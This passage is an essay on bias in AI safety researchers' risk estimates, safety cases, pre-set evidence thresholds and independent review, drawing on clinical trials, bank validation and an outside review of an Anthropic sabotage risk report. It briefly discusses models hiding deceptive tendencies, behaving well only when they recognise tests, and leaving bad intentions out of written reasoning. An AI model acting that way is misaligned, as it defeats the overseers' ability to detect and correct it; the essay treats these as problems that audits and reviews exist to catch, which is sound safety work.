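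Yudkowsky had already given a reason to doubt that people can keep beliefs separate in this way. *Entangled Truths, Contagious Lies* (2008) argues that facts are connected in more ways than a liar can foresee. A man who invents a business trip soon has to invent a client, and then a reason why his boss cannot come to the phone. Yudkowsky grants that not all lies lead to more lies like this, and the post is mostly about deceiving other people.

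*Dark Side Epistemology* applies the argument to self-deception. When asked for evidence, someone who insists there is a dragon in the garage may reply that beliefs about dragons don't need any. If a friend then explains why beliefs in general need evidence, the believer has to attack that rule too. Similarly, when Ana's detector misses 40 of 100 planted lies, she could call the test unfair, then decide that planted lies prove nothing, and finally doubt that any test could count against the detector, which would also make her a poor judge of other people's safety tests.

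Soares and Yudkowsky both argued from experience and examples, not experiments. Their views are closer than they seem. Yudkowsky thinks a false belief need not do lasting harm if its owner gives it up on discovering the mistake, and that the real danger is a belief its owner feels bound to protect. Soares's compartments might be safe for a private belief that nobody challenges. But certainty that a safety method will succeed is about the worst belief to compartmentalize, because a proponent must constantly defend the method in talks, replies to reviewers and funding applications.

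Soares exaggerated the danger to motivate himself, so if the exaggeration had affected his actual beliefs, it would have raised his risk estimate. A proponent who exaggerates the method's chances of success could end up lowering theirs.

People can also be wrong about which of their beliefs is false. Soares's fifteen years end around 2029, and his gut feeling may still turn out to be more accurate than his considered estimate.

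Ana already believes that a one in five chance of a reliable detector is worth several years of her life, and that belief is a safer source of motivation.

### Two beliefs in one bucket

Anna Salamon, a co-founder of the Center for Applied Rationality (CFAR), which teaches reasoning skills, describes how separate beliefs merge in *"Flinching away from truth" is often about protecting the epistemology*. It begins with a girl who wants to be a writer. Her teacher tells her that she has misspelt "ocean", and she insists that she hasn't. She treats whether she spelt the word correctly and whether she can become a writer as the same question, so admitting the mistake would mean giving up her ambition. Salamon calls this a *bucket error*, because the girl has put two questions in the same bucket.

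The girl's denial is less foolish than it looks, because she wrongly believes that writers can't misspell words. If she admitted the misspelling, she would falsely conclude that she can't become a writer. Telling her to face the facts won't help until somebody corrects that belief.

Researchers make bucket errors too. One reader of Salamon's post admitted avoiding the literature for fear of finding that an exciting idea was not original. A proponent of a safety method might put "my method works", "my career has been worthwhile" and "we will be fine" in the same bucket. Good news about the method then feels like good news about the world, which is spillover. The proponent also has a strong reason to explain away bad news about the method, because it feels like a sign that we will not survive.

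A simple way to separate optimism about a method from an estimate of overall risk is to write down the chance that the method works, then the chance of catastrophe if it does and if it doesn't. Suppose Ana's detector has a 20% chance of becoming reliable, and the chance of catastrophe is 5% with a reliable detector and 10% without one.

| | No catastrophe | Catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| The detector becomes reliable | 19% | 1% |
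| The detector fails | 72% | 8% |

The most likely outcome by far is that the detector fails and people are fine anyway. In 73% of cases, exactly one of the statements "my method works" and "we will be fine" is true, so one is a very poor guide to the other. The total risk is 9%, and it would still be 5% if the detector were certain to work.

We don't know how common this error is among AI researchers. CFAR's *Bucket Errors* acknowledges that no formal research supports the idea, though most people who took CFAR's courses recognised it. The error is related to a much better-studied habit that the psychologist Daniel Kahneman called substitution, in which people answer an easier question in place of a hard one. For example, a researcher asked how likely a catastrophe is might instead answer the easier question of how their research is going.

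### What happens when people take a side

If Ellie's detachment came easily, people could argue for a position at work and set it aside when asked for their honest opinion. *Conflict of interest and the intrusion of bias* (Moore, Tanlu and Bazerman, 2010) tested this in three experiments.

The study began with 139 professional auditors, nine of whom later withdrew their answers. Each auditor read five accounting cases in which the rules gave no clear answer. Half were told to imagine that the company had hired them, and the other half that an outside investor had. Those who imagined working for the company approved its accounts 29% of the time, against 21% for those who imagined working for the investor. The auditors had reason to be careful, because their previous employer, Arthur Andersen, had recently collapsed after a criminal conviction, and the consent form was titled "Auditor independence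 and bias".

The other two experiments each put 112 members of the public into groups of four, with a buyer, a seller and an agent for each. All four read the same information about a company that was for sale. Each agent advised their client, then gave the experimenters a valuation that the client would never see. The experimenters asked the agents to be as impartial as possible in this valuation, and paid them an extra $3 if it came within $3 million of the $14 million figure given by a panel of professors.

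| | Experiment on pay | Experiment on relationships |
|---|---|---|
| Private valuation by buyers' agents | $9.8 million | $11.3 million |
| Private valuation by sellers' agents | $17.6 million | $16.5 million |
| Gap between them | $7.8 million | $5.2 million |
| Part of the gap that agents put down to their roles | $1.0 million | $1.75 million |

The agents had no reason to slant their private figures and a small reason not to, so they probably believed what they wrote. Some were paid a fixed fee and gained nothing if their client got a good price. But neither how they were paid nor getting to know the client significantly changed the bias, so having a side seems to have been enough to cause it.

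The last row of the table matters most for anyone trying to correct for their own enthusiasm. Agents knew that their role had influenced them, but they underestimated the effect by a factor of about three in one experiment and almost eight in the other. They also overestimated their own accuracy. In the experiment on relationships, 57% bet that they were within $1.5 million of the professors, but only 25% were.

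These roles lasted for one session and the payments were small. A safety researcher has far more knowledge than the participants and a reputation for accuracy to protect, but also years of commitment. The experiments show the likely direction of the bias but give little evidence of its size in a laboratory like Ana's.

Peter Schwardmann, Egon Tripodi and Joël van der Weele found a similar effect in 2022 at international debating competitions, which assign experienced debaters to a side at random. The debaters' own beliefs about the facts moved towards the side they had to defend. The shift was smaller than in laboratory studies, but it persisted after debaters heard the other side's arguments and when they were paid more for accurate answers. Unlike the debaters, proponents of a safety method can choose the one they already favour, so the effect of arguing for it comes on top of this selection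 effect.

People may see risks more clearly before they commit to a decision than after. In 1995 the psychologists Shelley Taylor and Peter Gollwitzer compared people weighing up a personal decision with people planning how to carry out one they had already made. Those still deciding had a less flattering view of themselves and felt more vulnerable to misfortune. Gollwitzer had reported a related effect on people's sense of control in 1989, but that is not an independent replication, and the 1995 result needs a large modern one before anyone relies on it heavily.

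### Habits that might help

Resolving to be objective is unlikely to help much, since the agents were both told and paid to be objective and were still biased. Correcting one's own estimate for bias is only slightly better. If Ana suspects that enthusiasm has lowered her risk estimate by one percentage point, the actual reduction could easily be several times that.

Recording a risk estimate before taking up a project has better support, though nobody seems to have tested it on researchers. Moore and colleagues suggest that people who have taken in information from one side's point of view struggle to see it any other way. They cite a 1995 experiment by Linda Babcock and colleagues in which people negotiated over a legal case. Those who learned which side they were on only after reading the file were less biased than those who knew beforehand. The order matters. Some of the auditors made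 their own valuation before judging the company's, and this did not help, but they already knew whom they were working for.

Ana should write down her estimate before she accepts the job, with a separate figure for each route to catastrophe. Say she writes 5% for deception and 5% for misuse. Two years later she makes a new estimate without looking at the old one, and gets 3% and 2%. Her work on the detector might justify the lower figure for deception, but it doesn't explain why misuse fell by three points. If she can't find another reason, her optimism about the detector has probably lowered her estimate for misuse too.

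The old figure is only a point of comparison, because models will have changed in two years and someone about to join a project usually thinks well of it already. A researcher who joined long ago can still make a similar estimate when their contract is up for renewal and they might really leave, though the evidence for this is only as good as Taylor and Gollwitzer's result.

Writing separate forecasts for the method and for the danger also helps because forecasts about a method can come true or fail within months. Suppose Ana makes 20 of them, such as "the detector will catch 80 of 100 lies planted by another team by June", and gives each a 70% chance. If only nine come true, her forecasts were about 25 points too high. She also gives the detector a 60% chance of being reliable in time for the next model. Assuming a reliable detector would remove all of the deception risk, this cuts her estimate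 of that risk from 5% to 2%. If she lowers the 60% by 25 points to 35%, the deception risk becomes 3.25%. If she adds 5% for misuse, her total risk estimate rises from 7% to 8.25%.

This correction is crude, because 20 forecasts is a small sample and the detector's success is harder to predict than most of the outcomes in that sample. But it relies on actual outcomes instead of Ana's opinion of her own bias. It also correctly leaves the misuse figure unchanged.

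Ana can also decide in advance what would change her mind. Endorsement allows people to continue despite contrary evidence, and without a limit they could continue forever. Google DeepMind's interpretability team saw its sparse autoencoder scores improve through 2024 without knowing what score would make the tool useful. Ana might write that if the detector catches fewer than 70 of 100 lies planted by outsiders this year, she will halve her estimate of its chances.

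Ana should probably keep that condition separate from any decision to quit. She would have a strong reason to dispute a bad result if accepting it meant giving up the project, but she can accept it and keep working if it only means lowering her estimate from 20% to 10%. A colleague should keep a dated copy of the condition, because people can quietly rewrite conditions they set for themselves.

In conversation, the most useful habit may be to say whether she is stating an assumption or a belief, which takes only a few words. "I'm working on the assumption that this will succeed" and "I think this will succeed" sound similar, but only the second should influence a decision about release.

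These habits don't make Ana a neutral judge. She still decides whether three missing points of misuse risk have a good explanation. The agents in the experiments knew that their roles had influenced them but underestimated by how much. Her estimate is useful in a release decision, but somebody who did not build the detector should make one too.

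## Fixing in advance what evidence a safety claim needs

Ana can't fully correct for her own enthusiasm, but her employer can limit its effect on the decision to release the new model. Before anyone tests the model, the company can decide what evidence would justify releasing it. Even a researcher who is sure that a method works then has to produce that evidence, and nobody can lower the standard after seeing the results.

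### The worse the mistake, the stronger the evidence

Evidence never completely proves a hypothesis, so a scientist who accepts one has to judge that the evidence is strong enough. In *The Scientist Qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments* (1953), the philosopher Richard Rudner argued that this judgment depends on how serious a mistake would be. Someone who certifies that a drug contains no lethal dose of a poison needs to be much surer than someone who certifies a batch of belt buckles. Rudner wondered how sure the Manhattan Project's scientists had needed to be that the first atomic bomb would not start an uncontrollable chain reaction, and whether they had consciously asked themselves that question. The philosopher Carl Hempel later called the chance of wrongly accepting or rejecting a hypothesis *inductive risk*.

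For a release, simple arithmetic shows how sure is sure enough. Let B be the benefit if the release goes well, L the loss if it ends in disaster, and p the chance of disaster, and count not releasing as zero. Releasing is better on average if (1 − p) × B is greater than p × L, which is the same as:

p < B / (B + L)

The chance of disaster must be below 50% if the loss is as large as the benefit, and below 0.1% if the loss is 999 times the benefit.

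Research has a very different threshold. A method with a 5% chance of success is worth trying if success would be worth more than 19 times what a failure would waste. Richard Jeffrey, in *Valuation and Acceptance of Scientific Hypotheses* (1956), found a more extreme case in Plato, where Meno doubts that anyone can gain knowledge by inquiry and Socrates replies that people are better off trying. If knowledge is worth 1,000 times the wasted effort, trying is reasonable even with a one-in-a-thousand chance of success. Ana could therefore spend years on a method with a 5% chance of success and still oppose releasing a model with a 0.2% chance of causing a disaster.

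The release threshold depends heavily on whose losses the developer counts and what it would do instead of releasing now. A company that counts only its own losses, and could lose at most nine times what it stands to gain, would accept a 10% chance of disaster. A developer that doesn't release now can also usually get some of the benefit another way. Suppose waiting a year would make the model safe but lose a tenth of the benefit. Releasing now then gains only that tenth over waiting, so the threshold falls from 0.1% to 0.01%.

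#### Who should apply the threshold?

Jeffrey thought that scientists should assign probabilities to hypotheses rather than accept or reject them. A laboratory that tests a batch of polio vaccine does not know whether a doctor will give it to a child or a vet will give it to a monkey, and the two uses need different levels of assurance, so the laboratory should report one probability and let the doctor or vet decide. A developer could likewise apply different thresholds to one risk estimate, depending on who would get the model.

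Rudner had anticipated this proposal. He argued that a scientist who reports a probability of 1% has accepted the hypothesis that the probability is 1%, and so must have judged the evidence for that hypothesis strong enough. Jeffrey replied that scientists should not accept that hypothesis either, though he admitted that his view had serious difficulties and looked nothing like science as people normally practise it.

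Jeffrey's arrangement would suit Ana's company, because she could supply a probability but could not relax the threshold. But Heather Douglas, in *Inductive Risk and Values in Science* (2000), points out that scientists make choices with social consequences long before they report a result. They choose a method, decide which data to trust and interpret what they see, and each choice can make one kind of error more likely. Someone who sees only the final figure cannot undo those choices.

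Ana makes this kind of choice when she decides how strong a signal must be for her detector to raise an alarm. For example, a strict setting might wrongly flag 1% of honest models and catch 60% of deceptive ones, while a looser setting might wrongly flag 15% and catch 90%. If the chance of deception was 10% before the test, a clean result lowers it to 4.3% at the strict setting and 1.3% at the looser one. Ana might prefer the strict setting because false alarms make a detector look bad, while the public would probably prefer the looser one. MacGillivray (2019) recommends handling such value judgments in a structured decision analysis rather than informally within the risk assessment. The company could do this by choosing the setting itself before the test, or by asking Ana for results at several settings.

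Even a well-chosen threshold does little to guard against overconfident estimates. If a proponent puts the chance of disaster at 0.05%, that estimate falls below a threshold of 0.1% no matter how poor the reasons for it are. The company also needs rules about what evidence can lower the estimate.

### What "the audit found nothing" supports

A safety case can contain such rules if it records doubts as well as claims and evidence. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (Barrett, Fox and colleagues, 2025) describes a format that does this. The safety case's writers start with a broad claim, such as that releasing the model poses no unacceptable risk, and break it into narrower claims until they can support each one directly with evidence. At every step, they write down the assumption that connects the evidence to the claim.

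Reviewers then look for doubts. A reviewer may contradict a claim, question the quality of the evidence, or accept the evidence but deny that it supports the claim. Until somebody resolves a doubt, the claim it affects counts as unsupported, and so does every broader claim that depends on it.

Suppose Ana's company has an interpretability team audit its new model for two weeks, and the team finds nothing. One branch of the safety case might look like this:

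| Part of the case | Entry |
|---|---|
| Claim | The model has no severe hidden tendency to deceive people |
| Evidence | The interpretability audit found nothing |
| Assumption | The audit would probably have found such a tendency |
| Doubt | Nobody has measured how often the audit finds one |

Because of this doubt, the evidence for now supports only the much narrower claim that this team, using these tools for two weeks, saw no sign of deception in this version of the model. That narrower claim would be true even if the tools could not detect deception at all.

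To resolve the doubt, the company asks a different team to train hidden problems into 20 copies of the model. The auditors find the problems in 18, which suggests a sensitivity of 90%, but with only 20 copies the true figure could plausibly be as low as 72%. If the chance of a deceptive tendency was 10% before the audit, the formula for a clean test gives a chance of 1.1% afterwards at 90% sensitivity, or 3% at 72%. If one such tendency in ten would lead to disaster, the chance of disaster is 0.11% or 0.3%, both above the 0.1% threshold.

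The company can calculate that getting below 0.1% would have required an audit with a sensitivity of about 91%. To be 95% confident of that sensitivity, the auditors would have had to find at least 32 planted problems without missing any. If every deceptive tendency would lead to disaster, the required sensitivity would have been 99.1%, and the auditors would have had to find more than 330 planted problems without missing any.

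The company should write the pass mark into the safety case before the audit begins, because otherwise 18 out of 20 will look like an excellent result to people who have spent years on the tools.

Planted problems may also be easier to find than natural ones, and adding more of them does not remove this doubt. Barrett and colleagues would allow the company to proceed with such a doubt only if it is minor and someone explicitly assesses and accepts the remaining risk. It is then clear who made that decision. Without the safety case, a reassuring sentence about the audit might have hidden the decision to accept the risk.

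### Leveson's objection

The best-known critic of safety cases is Nancy Leveson, an MIT engineer who studies accidents in complex systems. She objects to approving a system on the basis of an argument that it is safe, a practice she examined at length in *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation* (2011). In her slides for *Cost-Effective Safety Certification of Software-Intensive Systems*, she warns that people can always find evidence that something is safe, whether or not it is. People who set out to prove safety will focus on the evidence that helps and interpret the rest favourably, which psychologists call *confirmation bias*.

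Leveson's main example is the Nimrod, a British military aircraft that caught fire over Afghanistan in 2006, killing all 14 people on board. Its safety case had missed the danger. The official inquiry found that those who prepared the case had widely assumed the Nimrod was safe anyway because it had flown successfully for 30 years. The MIT Energy Initiative's *Risk management in the oil and gas industry* recounts that the inquiry blamed a "culture of paper safety" that had replaced real safety.

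Leveson would instead have developers follow a required process. In the mailing-list discussion *NYTimes: The Next Accident Awaits*, Leveson (2014) argued that this is not open to confirmation bias, because the developer does not choose which information to give the regulator.

Peter Wilkinson, in *Wilkinson Review of Leveson Paper* (2011, revised 2014), accepts the point about confirmation bias but not the conclusion. He helped to regulate North Sea oil platforms after the Piper Alpha disaster and later designed Australia's offshore safety regulator, so he has a stake in the question too. He argues that a competent regulator must challenge every safety case rigorously, and that the British and Australian systems were built around this. He adds that mandatory rules have the same weakness, since they imply that whoever follows them will be safe. He also disputes Leveson's statement that accident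 rates have been much higher in offshore oil and other industries that adopted safety cases, and says he found no source for it.

Other engineers are divided. Chris Hobbs's *Confirmation Bias within Safety Case Arguments* (2015) reports research suggesting that a safety case free of confirmation bias is extremely difficult, perhaps impossible, to produce. *Contextualizing & Confirmation Bias*, an engineer's post on the same mailing list as Leveson's, reports no such difference in practice. The engineer found that assessors seemed to work in much the same way whether or not the rules called for a safety case, and that some companies submitted the same arguments about the same equipment under both systems. Habli, Alexander and Hawkins (2020) take the risk of bias seriously, but note that one could ask whether any safety activity is worth the cost.

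Accident statistics can't settle the dispute, because major accidents are too rare to show what a safety case prevented. Leveson and Wilkinson agree that there are few rigorous studies. Leveson's alternative is hardly available in AI. Engineers have detailed standards for car electronics and aircraft software, based on long experience of what makes these systems fail, but Barrett and colleagues point out that no such standard exists for the most advanced AI models. A regulator could require a process today, but no one could say how safe a model would be after going through it.

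Developers can still borrow part of Leveson's approach by deciding in advance what evidence a safety claim needs, which leaves them less room to select evidence afterwards. Some evidence from medicine suggests that this matters. In 2015 Robert Kaplan and Veronica Irvin compared 55 large heart-disease trials funded by a US government institute. Of the 30 published before 2000, 17 found that the treatment improved the main outcome. Of the 25 published later, when researchers registered their trials and named the main outcome beforehand, only two did. Other things changed over those decades, and better existing treatments may have made improvement harder to show, but the fall from 57% to 8% is large enough to suggest that researchers had often been choosing their main outcome after seeing the data.

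Looking for ways a system could be unsafe also helps. Leveson describes an assessment of a new US missile defence system in which analysts who were not advocates for the system searched for ways it could launch a missile by accident. They found so many that deployment and testing stopped for six months. In many of these scenarios, every component was working as intended. A team trying to argue that each component was reliable could have written a strong case and missed all of those scenarios.

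### How much confidence a whole case can justify

A safety case with good evidence for each claim can still leave a lot of doubt about the conclusion, because the doubts add up. Barrett and colleagues showed this using one branch of a published template for arguing that a model cannot cause serious harm through cyberattacks. The claim in that branch is that if a new kind of attack appeared, the developer would take the model offline within seven days. The developer would need to detect the attack within one day, revise the safety case within the next five, and shut the model down within one more.

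This claim holds only if seven things are true: the evidence establishes each of the three steps, an assumption behind each piece of evidence is correct, and the steps follow one another without delay. Barrett and colleagues gave these seven parts invented probabilities of 60% to 90%, most of which would sound fairly reassuring on their own. Multiplying them gives 17% for the whole claim. A more cautious method, which adds up the doubts about each part and subtracts the total from 100%, gives zero.

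Being 95% confident in the claim would require about 99.3% confidence in each part. A case with 70 parts would require 99.93% confidence in each. Barrett and colleagues doubted that anyone could reach even 99.3%, particularly for a forecast such as whether executives would switch off a profitable model within a day.

These results are too harsh in some respects. A low figure means the argument fails to establish safety, not that the system is dangerous. The multiplication also treats the parts as independent and all necessary, so a team that spells out its assumptions gets a lower score than one that leaves them unstated. Separate arguments for the same claim can also strengthen each other. Two independent arguments that are each 80% likely to be sound give 96% confidence. But people easily overestimate how independent their arguments are, as the overlapping reasons in Anthropic's August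 report showed.

Barrett and colleagues tried to make the probabilities depend less on the developer's staff by using a panel of 50 copies of GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024. They gave the copies 40 different roles, such as economist or policy analyst. Each copy estimated a probability, saw a summary of the others' answers and revised its own, for up to five rounds. On 100 questions from the forecasting site Metaculus, the panel was better calibrated than the site's human forecasters, meaning that its stated probabilities were closer to how often the events happened. However, a forecaster who can't tell likely events from unlikely ones can still be perfectly calibrated by answering every question with the overall rate at which the events happen.

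The panel then judged eight doubts about the cyber template. It gave seven of them a 62% to 73% chance of being justified, including the doubt that evaluators under pressure might choose tasks that make the model look less capable. It gave a 19% chance to the eighth, that models scheme to get around the training used to test them. Repeated runs gave similar answers, but 50 copies of one model are likely to share its mistakes, so their agreement is weak evidence that they are right.

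Safety engineers are mostly sceptical of such numbers. Barrett and colleagues cite interviews with 19 practitioners, of whom 13 viewed numerical confidence negatively and one viewed it positively. They also cite work at NASA (2016), which found that some proposed methods give implausible results and that all need more validation before anyone relies on them to approve a critical system.

The calculation is more useful for deciding what to work on next. In the seven-day example, removing a doubt about detecting attacks would raise confidence from 17% to 25%, while removing a doubt about the shutdown would raise it only to 20%. The developer can make that comparison even if all the figures are rough. A release threshold is better based on measured quantities, such as how many planted problems an audit finds. Where nobody has measured anything, recording the doubt is more honest than giving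 a percentage.

### Should evidence about a model's internals decide?

A developer that sets its evidence requirements in advance also has to decide which evidence is essential. Konrad, Adam and colleagues (2026) argue in *The Open-Box Fallacy* that understanding a model's internals should not be the deciding condition for using it in sensitive areas such as health care, credit, hiring and criminal justice. A bad decision in these areas can ruin someone's life, but it is not the kind of catastrophe that developers' risk reports cover.

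They give two main reasons. First, a model can be good at one task and bad at another that looks similar, so regulators should approve particular uses rather than the model in general. In one experiment, management consultants did better on many tasks with AI, but on one complex task those using it were 19 percentage points less likely to reach the right answer. Second, societies already trust experts whose thinking nobody can inspect. Hospitals, for example, rely on surgeons' exams, supervised practice and patient outcomes, and on the power to revoke their licences.

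Konrad and colleagues would therefore require six things of any high-stakes use:

- Nearly all real use falls within the area that someone approved.
- Somebody can check the outputs.
- The operator watches for failures after release.
- A named person or organisation is responsible.
- People affected by a decision can get reasons and appeal.
- The operator has decided beforehand what would make it restrict or withdraw the system.

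If a system misses any one of the six requirements, it does not get approval, however strong it is on the other five. Konrad and colleagues cite a review of 692 AI medical devices approved in the United States, which found that only 62 had documentation that included a forward-looking study of how the device performed after release. They also grade how well existing rules in five areas, from medicine to criminal justice, meet the six requirements, and every area gets the lowest grade on at least one. The comparison with human institutions therefore supports their rule less than it first appears to, since those institutions seem to routinely approve things that barely meet one of the requirements.

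#### How much carries over to catastrophic risk

Part of the argument applies directly to interpretability. Even someone who completely understood a model's internals would not know who will use the model, for what, or whether anyone would notice a failure. A developer that treated an interpretability audit that found no problems as permission to release the model would be making the mistake that Konrad and colleagues describe.

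Their claim that such understanding is often unnecessary is much weaker for catastrophic risk. Hospitals can learn from a surgeon's mistakes because each harms few people, and they can stop the surgeon before the next operation. Monitoring, appeals and withdrawal come too late if the first failure is a catastrophe. Surgeons also can't usually fake competence in an operating theatre, whereas a model that recognises a test may behave well only while the test lasts. Konrad and colleagues cite an experiment in which Gemini 2.5 Pro was nearly as good as people at telling tests from real use. They accept that evidence about a model's internals is necessary where it is "the uniquely reliable signal", and hidden deception may be such a case.

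One of their main pieces of evidence also matters less for deciding whether to release a model than for deciding whether it can be repaired. In a clinical study, researchers could detect hazards from a model's internal activity far more often than the model's answers reflected them (a gap of 53 percentage points), but they could not correct the answers with interpretability techniques. This is a good reason to doubt interpretability as a way to fix a model, but a developer that detects a dangerous tendency it cannot fix can still decline to release the model.

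The rule about the weakest requirement is the most useful part, provided that a developer applies it to protections against different dangers. An audit of the model's honesty does nothing about misuse, so it can't make up for weak protection there. The rule is too strict for several layers of protection against the same danger. If one layer misses 50% of attacks and another independently misses 10%, only 5% get past both, so the strong layer makes up for the weak one.

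The rule also depends on what counts as meeting a requirement. Konrad and colleagues mark each of the six as met only if it is present and well enough documented, and an enthusiastic reviewer could be generous about "well enough". Ana's company could avoid this by adding the interpretability audit to its list of requirements and setting the pass mark at all 32 planted problems. A failed audit would then block the release, and the company could not use a successful one to excuse a missing safeguard against misuse.

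## Giving the risk judgment to people who did not develop the method

Even with a pass mark of 32 planted problems, somebody has to plant the problems, count how many the auditors find, and rule on the doubtful ones. If Ana's own team does all this, her optimism can still affect the result. In medicine and banking, people who did not develop the drug or the calculation have long made such decisions, and AI companies have recently begun to try something similar.

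### Does a separate judge help?

Some clinical trials offer unusually direct evidence, because two people assessed the same patients and only one knew who was getting the new treatment. In 2012 the Danish researcher Asbjørn Hróbjartsson and colleagues combined 21 such trials. The assessors who knew exaggerated the treatment's effect by about 36% on average, measured by odds ratios. Most of the outcomes required some judgment, and so would deciding whether a model has deceived someone.

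An outside judge may not help much if the company chooses and pays them. In the Indian state of Gujarat, factories had to hire auditors to measure their pollution. The economists Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan reported in 2013 that these auditors tended to record emissions just below the legal limit when the true figure was higher. For a randomly chosen group of factories, the economists assigned the auditors at random, paid them from a central pool, and had other people repeat some of the measurements. In that group, auditors became about 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory met the limit, and the factories cut their pollution. The experiment changed several things at once, so it can't show how much the payment alone mattered.

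### Monitoring committees in clinical trials

The *sponsor* of a clinical trial, the company or agency responsible for it, can appoint a group of independent experts, called a *data monitoring committee*, to review the results as they come in. According to *Use of Data Monitoring Committees in Clinical Trials* (2024), draft guidance from the FDA, the US drug regulator, the committee is often the only group that can see the accumulating results for each treatment separately. Everyone else, including the sponsor, usually doesn't know which patients are getting the drug. After each review, the committee recommends continuing, changing or stopping the trial, and the sponsor decides what to do.

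The committee normally follows statistical rules that the sponsor fixed before the trial began, because repeated checking would otherwise produce false successes. If a drug does nothing and the committee applies the usual 5% test at each of five evenly spaced reviews, the drug has about a 14% chance of appearing to work at least once. Ana would have the same problem if she checked her detector's results every week and stopped testing when they looked good.

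US rules require a committee only for certain emergency trials in which patients cannot give consent. The FDA strongly recommends one whenever patients are at risk of death or serious harm.

One success of this approach came in 1989. Heart-attack survivors with irregular heartbeats were more likely to die, so many cardiologists prescribed drugs that suppressed the irregular beats. A government-funded trial tested whether this saved lives. Its committee found that patients on two of the drugs were dying more often, and the sponsor stopped that part of the trial. In the end, 63 of 755 patients on those two drugs had died, compared with 26 of 743 on a placebo. The drugs did suppress irregular heartbeats, so a proponent who judged them only by that measure would have thought they were working.

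Committees have also prevailed against large commercial interests. On 30 November 2006 Pfizer's chief executive described its cholesterol drug torcetrapib as one of the most important compounds of our generation. Two days later the monitoring committee told the company that 82 patients taking the drug had died, against 51 in the comparison group, and Pfizer ended development at once. It could legally have disputed the committee's advice, but it would have had to justify doing so to regulators, doctors and probably courts.

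A committee can fail when its members have a stake in the result. NPR reported in 2006 on the committee for a large trial of Merck's painkiller Vioxx. In late 1999 its members learned that nearly twice as many patients had suffered serious heart problems on Vioxx as on the comparison drug, and they let the trial continue. The chairman's family owned Merck shares. The members may have believed that the comparison drug protected the heart, as Merck later argued, but the shares make their decision harder to trust. Merck withdrew Vioxx in 2004.

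It also matters whom a committee can tell about its concerns. In March 2021 AstraZeneca announced that its Covid vaccine had been 79% effective in an American trial. The monitoring committee told both the company and US health officials that it was concerned the figure relied on outdated data, so the company could not have suppressed the objection. The officials made it public within a day, and AstraZeneca soon published an updated figure of 76%, a small correction.

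### Independent validation in banks

Banks use statistical models to estimate, for example, how much a portfolio could lose on a bad day. In 2011 US regulators issued guidance, known as SR 11-7, on checking these models. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026) replaced it in April.

At a bank, developers build and test a model. Validators then examine its assumptions, its data and the developers' tests, and compare its estimates with what later happens. The Federal Reserve calls this kind of scrutiny *effective challenge*. Validators need enough expertise to criticise the model, enough independence to stay objective, and enough standing in the bank to get it changed. If the bank bought the model, the vendor may withhold the code or data, and the validators have to work without them.

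Banks generally validate a model before using it, though the guidance allows them to use it earlier, with extra controls, if the business need is urgent. Each bank decides what happens when a validator objects. Regulators will not criticise a bank merely for departing from the guidance, but they can act if poor control of its models leads to unsafe practices or breaks the law.

In January 2012, JPMorgan Chase adopted a new model for estimating possible losses at the investment office behind the "London Whale" trades, which eventually lost more than $6 billion. A mathematician in that office had built the model, and a separate review group approved it even though staff had to copy figures between spreadsheets by hand. The estimate promptly fell by about half, which brought the office back within its risk limit, and traders then increased their positions. The bank later found that one formula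 divided by a sum instead of an average, which had probably lowered the estimate.

Something close to this spillover happened at a bank. Staff trusted a new model too much, their risk estimate fell, and the traders took more risk. The model's reviewers were separate from its developers but did not test it hard enough.

Under the 2011 guidance, validators were supposed to have no stake in whether a model passed. Developers could still do the validation work they were best placed to do, provided that independent people reviewed it critically. The 2026 version puts less weight on organisational structure and says that the quality of validation depends on how rigorous the review is. JPMorgan's experience supports the emphasis on rigour, but a reviewer who answers to the traders may not stay rigorous for long. It is hard to know how well the system works overall, because the losses that validators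 prevented can't be observed.

The new guidance does not apply to generative AI, which the Federal Reserve considers too new and fast-changing to include.

### Two reviews of one Anthropic report

In 2025, Anthropic tried both internal and outside review on its pilot report about the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4. Bowman and colleagues wrote the report. Daniel Ziegler and Evan Hubinger reviewed it for the company's Alignment Stress-Testing team, which exists to challenge arguments like the ones in the report. Hubinger was a good choice for finding weaknesses in a reassuring report because he thinks the hard part of alignment has barely begun.

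METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) describes the outside review. A small METR team received the full draft report on 20 August and a draft of the internal review shortly afterwards. The team also saw sample data from the alignment assessment. Early on, it asked Anthropic to confirm a list of assumptions, including that nobody had trained the model to hide its abilities and that the model's written reasoning wasn't misleadingly innocent.

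Anthropic had said that training put negligible pressure on the model's written reasoning. Part of the safety argument relied on reading that reasoning, and a model penalized for writing down bad intentions may learn to leave them out. When METR asked for details, Anthropic investigated, found that the pressure may not have been negligible, and revised the report.

Only people inside Anthropic could have found this, but they looked because an outsider asked.

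The review improved the report in other ways too. An earlier version of METR's review listed 6 significant issues and 17 minor ones, and the final version listed 3 significant and 9 minor. Both reviewing teams agreed that the risk was low. Bowman and colleagues credit the exercise with changes to how Anthropic trains its models, though they did not accept every criticism.

The reviewers still had to take a lot on trust. METR could not verify Anthropic's estimates of how much computing power had gone into its models. To check the company's answers for misrepresentation, METR wanted to interview employees who had not seen them, but it had managed only one interview by the time it published. Anthropic also reviewed the text before publication under a confidentiality agreement, but made no changes.

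Neither team could have stopped a release, because Opus 4 had been public since May.

### Who can hold back a model

Several bodies inside or attached to AI companies have more formal power. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose members have no financial stake in the company, can elect a majority of the company's board. The Trust can also request an outside review, but there is no public sign that it has done so. Anthropic itself arranged the reviews by METR.

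At OpenAI, an internal Safety Advisory Group reviews the evidence on a model's dangerous capabilities and safeguards, then makes a recommendation. The company's leaders appoint the group's members and make the decision. A committee of the board oversees them and can delay a release. At Google DeepMind, internal councils decide whether a safety case is good enough when a model reaches one of the company's danger thresholds. These groups can act quickly and see confidential material, but most of their members work for the company, and outsiders rarely learn what they advised.

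The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, is more demanding. Companies can sign it to help show that they comply with the EU's AI Act, and Anthropic, Google and OpenAI have signed it. Its safety chapter requires a company to make someone, such as its head of internal audit, responsible for *assurance*. That person has to satisfy the board or another independent body that the company assesses and reduces risk adequately, with outside help where appropriate.

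Signatories must also have qualified independent evaluators test their most capable models, unless a model is at least as safe as one that has already been through the process, or the company searched early and could not find a qualified evaluator. The first exception is riskier. Anthropic's July 2026 rating of Opus 5 relied partly on a comparison with an earlier model and soon looked doubtful.

### Evaluators inside the companies

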